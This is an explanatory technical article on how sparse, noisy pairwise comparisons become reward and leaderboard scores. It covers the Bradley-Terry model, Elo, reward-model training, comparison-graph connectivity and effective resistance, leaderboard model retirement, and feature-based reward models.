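# Aggregating sparse, noisy pairwise judgments into reward scores

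## How do pairwise judgments become reward scores?

A reward score is a number that represents how good an AI system's answer is. Developers use reward scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and use closely related scores to rank finished models. Most of these scores come from comparisons. A person, or another language model acting as judge, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a statistical procedure turns many such choices into scores. This procedure underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that owes much of its modern form to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that work, simulated robots and Atari-playing programs learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long.

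Here, an *item* is anything that receives a score, such as a chess player, a language model, or one response to one prompt. A *comparison* is one judgment of which of two items is better, sometimes with a tie allowed.

### Why compare instead of grade

People use number scales differently. One grader may give a 4 to work that another would give a 3, so an average grade reflects the graders' habits as well as the quality of the work. Asking only which of two items is better removes that problem. It is also quick, and the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds for a typical choice.

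In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions, once by grading them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they all match, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the grades. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension. The experts made far more comparisons (45,900) than grades (3,750), but comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

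AI judges also tend to be more reliable when they compare items than when they score them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges agreed on which of two pieces of advice was better 88% of the time when they compared the pair directly, and 75% of the time when they scored each piece separately. To reach the same reliability, separate scoring needed about seven calls to the judge per candidate, while comparison needed 1.6. However, separate scores for overall quality were already fairly reliable, so the gain from comparison depends on what the judge is assessing.

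Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right, because judges with the same bias toward confident prose will agree with each other. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that an AI judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without improving them. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% for verdicts from separate scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical separate scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. Comparing answers side by side magnifies any difference between them, whether or not it is relevant.

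A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good, so any scale has to come from the pattern of results across comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way of fitting them together is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

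Two items with equal scores are equally likely to win. A gap of 0.69 gives the higher-scoring item odds of 2 to 1, and a gap of 1.39 gives it 4 to 1. An item with score $s_i$ has *strength* $e^{s_i}$, and the odds between two items are the ratio of their strengths. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. This strong assumption lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made.

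The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents more than a dozen separate arguments that lead to the same formula. The main alternative, the Thurstone model, replaces the logistic curve $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal curve and usually gives very similar results.

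To get scores from data, one looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable, the *maximum-likelihood* fit. If $c_{ij}$ counts how often $i$ beat $j$, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

$$\ell(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big[c_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)+c_{ji}\log\sigma(s_j-s_i)\Big].$$

This function has a single peak, provided the comparisons link the items well enough for a finite answer to exist. Hamilton and colleagues explain that at the peak, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which gives a quick check on any fit.

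Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are compared 30 times per pair, and A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C 22 times each. A then has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. The fitted strengths are in the ratio 4:2:1, which corresponds to scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69.

| Pair | Observed wins | Fitted win rate | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 22 of 30 (73%) | 67% | 20 |
| B over C | 22 of 30 (73%) | 67% | 20 |
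| A over C | 22 of 30 (73%) | 80% | 24 |

Each answer's expected wins match its actual total: 20 + 24 = 44 for A, 10 + 20 = 30 for B, and 10 + 6 = 16 for C. But expected and actual wins differ within every pair. If A beat B 73% of the time and B beat C equally often, the model would require A to beat C about 88% of the time. In the data, A beat C only 73% of the time, so the fitted scores are a compromise. With only 30 comparisons per pair, the mismatch could easily be due to chance. The log-likelihood is −53.2 at the fitted scores, against −52.2 if each pair could have its own win rate and −62.4 if all three answers were equally good.

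Zermelo's method for finding the peak starts with equal strengths, then repeatedly replaces each item's strength $\pi_i$ with its total wins divided by $\sum_j m_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, where $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. In the example, the ratio of A's strength to C's rises from 1 to 2.75 after one round and 3.50 after two, and eventually converges to 4. The method always converges to the peak but can be slow. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) covers a family of variants, one of which is usually much faster.

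Adding 100 to every score in the example gives 100.69, 100 and 99.31, but every gap stays the same, and so does every predicted win rate. Comparison data therefore cannot favour one set of scores over the other, and a single score has meaning only relative to the others. By convention, statisticians either make the scores sum to zero, as above, or fix one item's score at zero, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes.

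### Elo: the same idea, one result at a time

Chess federations cannot refit a century of games after each tournament. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, instead nudges two ratings after each result:

$$\text{new rating}=\text{old rating}+K\,(\text{result}-\text{expected result}).$$

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends only on the rating gap. The current International Chess Federation rules (FIDE, 2023) set $K$ at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached a rating of 2400.

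Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1600, both with $K=20$. FIDE's table gives the weaker player an expected result of 0.36. The winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.36) = 12.8 points and the loser loses the same amount, so the ratings move to 1512.8 and 1587.2. The weaker player's expected result in a rematch rises to 0.40. If the favourite had won, each rating would have moved by only 7.2 points, because that result was more likely.

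Elo's link with Bradley-Terry is exact once the points are rescaled to the logistic curve. The slope of a single game's log-likelihood with respect to a player's score is that player's result minus the expected result. Elo takes a small step up that slope after every game, which is why *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) treats it as a form of online gradient descent, with $K$ as the step size. The scores never settle completely, because the last few games always affect them. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, began with Elo and switched in 2023 to a Bradley-Terry fit over all its votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update reported that the switch made the ratings significantly more stable.

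### From scores to a reward model

A *reward model* is a neural network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. In practice it is usually a language model with its last layer exchanged for one that produces a single number. Its training data are triples: a prompt, the response $y^+$ that the judge preferred, and the response $y^-$ that the judge rejected. The loss for one triple is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood:

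$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the network scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. As in Elo, a surprising result changes the scores more than an expected one, with a gradient of magnitude 0.88 when the preferred response is behind and 0.12 when it is ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss as the most common objective for reward models, and recent work such as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses it, often with preference data from AI judges.

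Christiano and colleagues adjusted their early version by counting a tie as half a win for each side and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They made the second adjustment because human raters still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. The plain formula gives a careless click on such a pair almost no probability, so the fit has to change a lot to accommodate even one.

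In this setting, the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a triple answer the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a formal result that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Training on such pairs therefore gives no direct reason for a score of 3 on a cooking question to mean the same thing as a score of 3 on a legal one.

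### What training does with the scores

A language model, seen as a *policy*, assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response. RLHF adjusts those probabilities to raise the average reward, but it charges a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, times a strength $\beta$:

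$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The best policy has a simple form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set at the foundation of their survey of training methods:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. A constant added to every reward for a prompt disappears into $Z(x)$, so the arbitrary zero point does no harm here.

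The size of the reward gaps affects the best policy, and the effect is stronger when $\beta$ is smaller. Suppose A, B and C from the example are the only answers to a prompt, and the reference policy gives each a one-third chance. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives them 57%, 29% and 14%. With $\beta=0.5$, it gives them 76%, 19% and 5%, and with $\beta=0.1$, it gives A 99.9%. A smaller $\beta$ also amplifies errors in the rewards. At $\beta=0.1$, a mistake of half a point in the gap between two answers changes their odds by a factor of about 150.

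*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough for generating several answers and keeping the top-scoring one, but not for the policy above, which behaves differently under two reward models that rank responses identically but have different gaps between scores.

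Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, writes the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model to relate rewards to comparisons.

### Scoring models and scoring responses

The same formula has two uses, with very different amounts of data. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Each vote compares two models, so the average model had been in about 43,000 comparisons. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1,527 and the runner-up 1,520. On the chess scale, a 7-point lead means winning about 51 contests in 100, and it takes thousands of votes to detect so small an advantage. Arena needs scores only for the models on its list, and it can wait for more votes when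 a new model arrives.

In reward modelling the items are single responses, and a typical response appears in exactly one comparison. Sun and colleagues set the two cases side by side: $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. For 100,000 responses that is roughly 1.2 million comparisons, constants aside, against the 50,000 available. Nor would a separate score for each response mean much. A response that has won its only comparison has a perfect record, and no finite score gap fits a perfect record best. (FIDE's conversion table meets the same problem and prints a notional 800 points.)

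The reward model must also score text that no judge has seen, since the policy keeps generating new responses during training. It can do this only because it computes every score from the words of the prompt and response, using one shared set of weights, so a comparison involving one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers. Unlike a leaderboard score, which summarises tens of thousands of judgments about the item itself, a reward score is mostly a prediction from judgments about other items.

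Reward scores can misrepresent the judgments behind them, or the quality they are meant to measure, for three reasons. One is that there are too few comparisons, so the gaps between items' scores depend on chance or on the network's extrapolation.

Some preferences don't fit on a single scale. For example, three answers can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Milder misfits are common. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large sets of real results, from chess and tennis to votes on language models, and rejected it in all eight.

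Finally, Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula can arise from differences between judges, even if no individual judge ever wavers, as long as tastes vary in a particular way. A score gap of 0.69 between two answers may then mean that every judge would pick the first about two-thirds of the time, or that two-thirds of judges would always pick the first and one-third would always pick the other. Data with only one judgment per pair can't distinguish these cases.

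## Which items must be compared before their scores mean anything?

Only the gaps between scores have meaning, so an item's score depends on the chains of results that link it to other items. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford found the exact condition under which those chains suffice. However the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner of each comparison to the loser, it must be possible to travel from any item to any other along the arrows. Fang and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry model has a single, finite best fit when this condition holds (apart from an arbitrary constant added to every score), and otherwise it does not.

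Whether the condition holds depends on which items beat which, and the number of comparisons matters only indirectly. Three comparisons satisfy it if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the fit then gives all three items the same score. But if A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the condition fails even with 1,000 comparisons of each pair.

### Missing links and missing losses

Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D leaves the probability of every observed result unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether A is better than C. Training data for reward models usually has the same gap, because judges compare responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts. Only the network's shared weights can link scores across prompts.

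An undefeated item causes a different problem, because a larger score gap always fits a perfect record better, so no finite gap is best. If A has beaten B ten times out of ten, a gap of 2 between their scores gives that record a probability of 28%, a gap of 4 gives it 83%, and a gap of 6 gives it 98%. Similarly, if a group of items never loses to the rest, the gap between the group and the rest is infinite, even if the gaps inside the group are finite. More comparisons help only if they produce an upset, which may take many comparisons. If the stronger item has a 99% chance of winning each comparison, there is still a 37% chance that it wins 100 in a row.

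The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which subtracts a penalty for extreme scores from the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(s)-\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

This penalized likelihood always has a single finite peak. Adding the penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\rho$. When an item has many wins and many losses, the penalty hardly moves its score. When Ford's condition fails, the penalty supplies the information that the comparisons lack. For example, A's ten straight wins over B give a score gap of 2.1 with $\rho=1$ (an 89% win rate), 3.9 with $\rho=0.1$ (98%) and 5.8 with $\rho=0.01$ (99.7%).

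On a disconnected graph, the penalty makes the scores in each connected group average zero. If one group contains grandmasters and the other contains beginners, the average grandmaster and the average beginner get the same score. The software still prints a complete ranking, with no warning that it depends on assuming the groups are equal on average.

### How many random comparisons connect everything?

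Suppose there are $n$ items and judges compare each possible pair with probability $p$. Each item has about $pn$ opponents on average, and the chance that it has none is about $e^{-pn}$. The expected number of items with no opponent is therefore about $n e^{-pn}$, which drops below one only when $pn$ exceeds $\log n$ (the natural logarithm). With 1,000 items, that means about 7 opponents per item and 3,450 comparisons in total. Planning the pairs in advance could connect the same items with 999 comparisons.

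Below this threshold, a large random graph almost certainly falls into separate pieces. Above it, the fitted scores may still be inaccurate. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, proved that every score converges to its true value as the number of items grows, provided that each item has on the order of $(\log n)^3$ opponents. For 1,000 items that is about 330, ignoring constants. Fang and colleagues report that later work lowered the requirement to the order of $\log n$. With random pairs, accurate scores therefore require only a constant factor more comparisons than connecting the items does. These results assume that the true scores stay within a fixed range, because upsets are too rare when pairs are very lopsided.

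### Comparisons as wires

Two connected graphs can differ greatly in how well they pin down the scores. The standard tool for measuring this is the graph's *Laplacian* matrix $L$, which has one row and one column per item. The diagonal entry for item $i$ is the number of comparisons that involve $i$, and the entry for the pair $i,j$ is $-m_{ij}$, where $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between them. For any list of numbers $v$, one per item,

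$$v^\top L\,v=\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

If $v_i$ is the error in item $i$'s score, this sum measures how strongly the comparisons conflict with that pattern of errors. The sum is zero if every score is off by the same amount, which is harmless. On a disconnected graph, it is also zero if all the scores in one connected component are off by the same amount, even though this changes how those items score relative to the rest.

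The *spectral gap* $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, is the smallest value the sum can take when the errors add up to zero and their squares add up to one. It therefore corresponds to the kind of error that is hardest to detect from the comparisons. A spectral gap of zero means the graph is disconnected, and a small one usually means there is a bottleneck.

The spectral gap describes the whole graph, while the *effective resistance* describes a particular pair of items. If every comparison is a one-ohm wire, and one amp of current enters at item $i$ and leaves at item $j$, the voltage between the two items equals their effective resistance $R_{ij}$. Resistances add along a chain, and parallel routes lower the total, so ten comparisons of the same pair act as a single wire of a tenth of an ohm.

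The electrical picture gives the exact variance of a score difference, to a good approximation when there are plenty of comparisons. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ beats $j$, and let $\xi_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$ minus the expected number, $m_{ij}p_{ij}$. This is $i$'s luck against $j$. In a Bradley-Terry fit, every item's expected wins equal its actual wins, so the fitted scores must shift to absorb the luck. The slope of the logistic curve is $p(1-p)$. If the fitted scores differ from the true ones by small errors $\delta_i$, then $i$'s expected wins over $j$ change by $m_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})(\delta_i-\delta_j)$. Adding up over all of $i$'s opponents gives

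$$\sum_j w_{ij}(\delta_i-\delta_j)=\sum_j \xi_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}).$$

This equation also describes an electrical circuit in which the weights $w_{ij}$ are conductances (the reciprocals of resistances), the score errors are voltages, and each item's total luck is a current entering at that item.

What remains is the size of those currents. The number of wins in $m_{ij}$ independent comparisons has variance $m_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, which is $w_{ij}$ again. One item's good luck is its opponent's bad luck, so the currents at $i$ and $j$ have covariance $-w_{ij}$. The covariance matrix of the currents is therefore the Laplacian $L_w$ built from the weights $w_{ij}$. Solving the circuit multiplies the currents by $L_w^{\dagger}$, the inverse of $L_w$ once one rules out the arbitrary constant. The score errors then have covariance $L_w^{\dagger}L_wL_w^{\dagger}=L_w^{\dagger}$,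 and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s_i-\hat s_j)=(e_i-e_j)^\top L_w^{\dagger}\,(e_i-e_j)=R^{w}_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a 1 for item $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The variance of a score difference is the effective resistance between the two items, with each comparison weighted by $p(1-p)$.

That weight is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 when it wins 99%. About 25 comparisons of a 99-to-1 pair therefore give as much information about the score gap as one comparison of an even pair. A link between two very unequal items may satisfy Ford's condition but provide almost no information about how far apart their scores are.

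### Five items and 400 comparisons

Take five equally good items, A to E, and a budget of 400 comparisons. Every comparison has weight 0.25.

In a chain design, judges compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E, 100 times each. Each link has a conductance of 25 and therefore a resistance of 0.04. The resistances of the four links between A and E add up to 0.16, so the standard error of the score difference between A and E is √0.16 = 0.4.

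The other design spreads the budget over all ten pairs, with 40 comparisons each, so each pair has conductance 10. A direct wire connects A and E, as do three indirect routes, one each through B, C and D. Each indirect route is two wires in series, so its conductance is 5. (By symmetry, B, C and D are at the same voltage, so no current flows between them.) The total conductance is 10 + 15 = 25, so the resistance is 0.04 and the standard error is 0.2.

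| Design | Comparisons per link | Standard error, pairs that meet | Largest standard error | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 38 |
| Star (all against one hub) | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 100 |
| Ring | 80 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 111 |
| All pairs | 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 200 |

A and E are equally good, but a fit to the chain will often predict that one of them beats the other at least 60% of the time. In 95% of fits, the predicted win rate is between 31% and 69%. When all pairs are compared, the range is 40% to 60%. The chain would need 1,600 comparisons to be as accurate for A and E.

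The standard error for compared pairs is 0.2 in every row because, in any connected network, the sum of each link's conductance times its effective resistance equals the number of items minus one. Here that sum is 4 and the total conductance is 100, so the average resistance of the links, weighted by conductance, is 0.04 in any design, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.2. A bad design increases the standard error for pairs that judges never compare.

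A chain's disadvantage grows with the number of items. For $n$ equally good items and the same total number of comparisons, the variance of the estimated score difference between the two ends of a chain is $n-1$ times the variance under the all-pairs design. The ratio is 4 for five items and 99 for 100 items.

### How the shape of the graph limits accuracy

Changing how the scores are fitted can't reduce the error much on a badly connected graph. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved limits that apply to every possible estimator for the Bradley-Terry model, the Thurstone model and similar ones. The limits are on the sum of the squared errors in the items' scores, in the worst case over all true scores within a fixed range. Their upper bound for the maximum-likelihood fit is proportional to $n/\lambda_2$, where $n$ is the number of items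 and $\lambda_2$ is the spectral gap of the comparison graph. The table gives their rates, without constant factors, when judges spread $M$ comparisons evenly over the links.

| Shape of the comparison graph | Worst-case total squared error |
|---|---|
| All pairs | $n^2/M$ |
| Star | $n^2/M$ |
| Expander (few opponents each, no bottleneck) | $n^2/M$ |
| Square grid | between $n^2/M$ and $n^3/M$ |
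| Chain or ring | between $n^3/M$ and $n^4/M$ |
| Barbell (two complete groups, one link between them) | between $n^3/M$ and $n^4/M$ |

The best achievable rate for any graph is $n^2/M$. At that rate, doubling the number of items doubles the comparisons needed for the same average accuracy per item. On a chain, it at least quadruples them. When comparisons are scarce, an expander is the most practical of the good designs because each item needs only a fixed number of opponents, whereas comparing all pairs even once takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the chain and the barbell had the highest.

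The barbell shows that score differences can be imprecise even when there are many comparisons. Suppose there are two groups of 50 equally good items. Judges compare every pair within each group ten times, and also compare one item from the first group with one from the second ten times. That makes 24,510 comparisons, or about 490 per item. The standard error of the difference in scores is 0.13 for two items in the same group and 0.66 for typical items in different groups. The second is larger because only the ten comparisons between the groups provide information about the gap between them. Ten more comparisons between the groups, using a different pair, would nearly halve the variance of the estimated gap, while ten thousand more within the groups would barely change it.

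### Accuracy on any graph

Shah and colleagues bounded the total error, which can hide a few very bad scores. Theorems about individual pairs used to require a fairly even graph, or technical conditions that were hard to check. In October 2026, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed those requirements. They showed that, with high probability and for all pairs at once, the error in a score difference is at most a constant times

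$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\,\log n}\;+\;\frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

The bound holds when the true scores stay within a fixed range and $\lambda_2$ is much larger than $(\log n)^2$, even if some items have thousands of comparisons and others only a few dozen. When pairs are chosen at random, it is enough that each pair is compared with probability well above $(\log n)^2/n$, no matter how much more often judges choose some pairs than others.

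The square-root term is the standard error from the circuit argument, enlarged to cover all pairs at once. The other term is a bias left out of the circuit argument, which treats the logistic curve as a straight line. Because the curve bends, errors in the other items' scores don't cancel completely.

Han and colleagues constructed a case in which the bias is larger than the standard error. Two hub items have true scores of 0.69 and −0.69. Judges compare each hub $k$ times with each of the remaining items, which all have a true score of 0, and make no other comparisons. With 2,048 items and $k=50$, each hub has over 100,000 comparisons, and the standard error of the gap between the hubs is only 0.009. But the estimated gap is about 0.015 too large, because each ordinary item has just 100 comparisons and a noisy score of its own. The bias stays larger than the standard error until $k$ reaches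 about 200. A bias this small is harmless in itself, but it is enough to make a confidence interval for the hubs misleading.

In a real network, the bias can be much smaller than the bound allows. Han and colleagues simulated new results for the schedule of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, treating the fitted scores as the truth. The schedule has 1,076 players and 124,005 matches, but only about 11% of the possible pairs ever met. The calculated standard errors for pairs of players ranged from 0.10 to 0.64, and actual errors rose with them, as the theory predicts. In nine pairs that the researchers examined closely, four of which had never played each other, the error due to curvature was only 2 to 10% of the standard error. Because the simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this tests whether the schedule links the players well enough, not whether real tennis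 follows the model.

Han and colleagues show that when a graph is well connected and judges compare each pair at most once, the effective resistance between items $i$ and $j$ is close to $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons involving item $i$. It therefore depends little on the rest of the graph. If two items have 100 comparisons each, all against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.28.

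### What the model contributes

All of these calculations rely on the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain, or on a similar rule. A weaker assumption, *strong stochastic transitivity*, requires only that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. If both rates are 70%, A's win rate over C could be anything from 70% to 100%, whereas under Bradley-Terry it must be 84%. Narrowing that range requires comparing A with C directly, because further comparisons of A with B and of B with C won't help.

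*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) works out how much is lost in an even simpler case, *noisy sorting*, in which the better item always wins with the same probability, however large the difference in quality. Suppose that probability is 75% and the comparison graph is a star. Every item better than the hub beats it 75% of the time, so the results don't show which of those items is best. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same results would show that they are all equally good.

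Their theorem applies even with unlimited data on every link. If the largest set of items with no comparisons among them has $a$ members, the worst-case mean squared error in the estimated win probabilities is at least $a(a-1)/4n^2$. For a star with 100 items, that is 0.24. Guessing 50% for every pair would give an error of at most 0.25, so in the worst case even infinitely many comparisons against the hub are barely better than guessing. Chains and the barbell also fail. Under these weaker assumptions, good coverage requires a denser graph, with direct comparisons throughout the ranking.

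Assigning items to positions in the design at random can recover some of the loss. The average error then falls as items have more opponents. Pananjady and colleagues show that even two groups with no comparisons between them can then work, because a random split puts items of similar quality in both. Stars and chains still fail, since most items have only one or two opponents. The groups on a public leaderboard are far from random, because language models tend to be compared with others from about the same date, and newer models are usually better.

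Tang and colleagues found that real results often depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Effective resistance measures only the error due to chance. When a score difference depends on a long chain of comparisons, any error in the multiplication rule also affects it, and the standard error doesn't include that error.

### When a leaderboard retires models

Once a leaderboard stops showing a model, later models can't be compared with it directly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that, of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, the site had retired 205 without announcing it. The site's code listed only 47 as retired.

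To see what missing links could do, they simulated seven models with the following true ratings.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 1450 | 1390 | 1250 | 1200 | 1101 | 1150 | 1000 |

Both versions of the simulation used Arena's own code to compute scores from 2,000 battles. In one version, any two models could be paired, and the ranking matched the true one. In the other, each model could be paired with only some of the others, and the ranking put models D, E, F and G in the wrong places.

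Singh and colleagues call the second graph both sparse and disconnected, but these would cause ranking errors in different ways. If the graph was disconnected, Ford's condition failed, and the software's defaults determined the order of models in different pieces. If it was connected but sparse, the errors were due to chance. Chance seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if the seven models formed a chain with 333 battles per link, the standard error between neighbours would be about 19 rating points, and the gaps between consecutive misplaced models are 49 to 101 points. The simulation is therefore best read as showing what happens when links are missing altogether.

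Singh and colleagues say only that the real leaderboard's comparison graph could become disconnected. A retired model's old votes stay in the fit, so it remains linked to newer models through any model that played against both. Splitting the graph completely would require replacing almost every model at once. A more realistic danger is a barbell, in which two generations of models have many battles within each generation and few between them. Singh and colleagues recommend retiring the weakest 30% within each of three categories (proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source), partly to keep the graph connected. That rule would protect strong models in each category, but it wouldn't guarantee enough battles between old and new ones.

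In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones. It disputed several other claims, including the figures for open models' share of the leaderboard and for the benefits of private testing, but did not address the simulation of missing links.

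## How can a reward model score responses that were compared once or never?

Preference data for reward models usually violates all the conditions in the previous section. If 100,000 responses are each compared once, the comparison graph consists of 50,000 isolated pairs. Its spectral gap is zero, and Ford's condition fails even within a pair. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because every new comparison adds two new responses.

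Regularisation makes the scores finite but not useful. With a penalty of $\rho=1$, every preferred response scores 0.34 and every rejected one scores −0.34. All 50,000 preferred responses tie, whether they beat an excellent answer or a terrible one. A response that nobody has compared gets the default score of zero.

### Scores computed from features

The way out is to compute each score from features that responses share. As Sun and colleagues note, sports analysts have the same problem when they rate a team that hasn't played yet, and they use features such as its composition and funding. In 1973 Springall built this idea into the Bradley-Terry model by making the score a weighted sum of features:

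$$r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y),\qquad P(y\text{ beats }y')=\sigma\big(w^\top[\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')]\big).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numerical features describing response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w$ holds one weight per feature. This *Bradley-Terry regression* is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. It has $d$ unknowns instead of one per response, and $d$ doesn't grow with the data.

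Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has one response that cites a source and one that doesn't, and judges prefer the one with the source 730 times. Each response is compared only once. If the reward model's only feature is whether a response cites a source, that feature's weight is log(730/270) = 0.99, with a standard error of 0.07. Any response that cites a source, including one that was never compared, scores 0.99 more than one that doesn't. But all responses with sources get the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

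Modern reward models replace hand-picked features with an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often thousands) that a language model computes from the text. A neural network then turns the embedding into a score.

### What theory guarantees as the data grows

Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained this way recovers the true score differences as the number of comparisons grows. They treat the embedding as fixed and assume that a response's true score is a smooth function of its embedding alone. The proof also requires that very lopsided comparisons are rare, that the network has a suitable size with most of its weights at zero, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

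The average error in the predicted preference probabilities, which they measure with a capped version of the KL divergence, then shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-q/(q+d)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The number $q$ is larger when the true score is smoother and lopsided comparisons are rarer. The errors in score differences shrink too, but they are larger for lopsided pairs, as on a comparison graph.

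This rate is very slow for realistic embeddings. With $q=4$, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons in 10 dimensions and about $10^{154}$ times as many in 2,048 dimensions. The theorem shows that the method is sound given unlimited comparisons, but it can't explain why reward models work with the amounts of data developers have. Sun and colleagues used only 5,000 to 40,000 simulated judgments to train networks that picked the best of 500 answers. The language model's earlier training has probably arranged the embeddings so that quality depends mostly on a few directions, which would make the problem much easier than the theorem assumes.

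*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the *regret*, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated score. This bound also improves slowly when there are many dimensions, but clear preferences make it improve faster. It is proportional to the mean squared error in the scores if the best response always wins clearly, but only to the cube root of that error if the best response often nearly ties with another. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 1,000 when wins are clear, but only 10 when near-ties are common.

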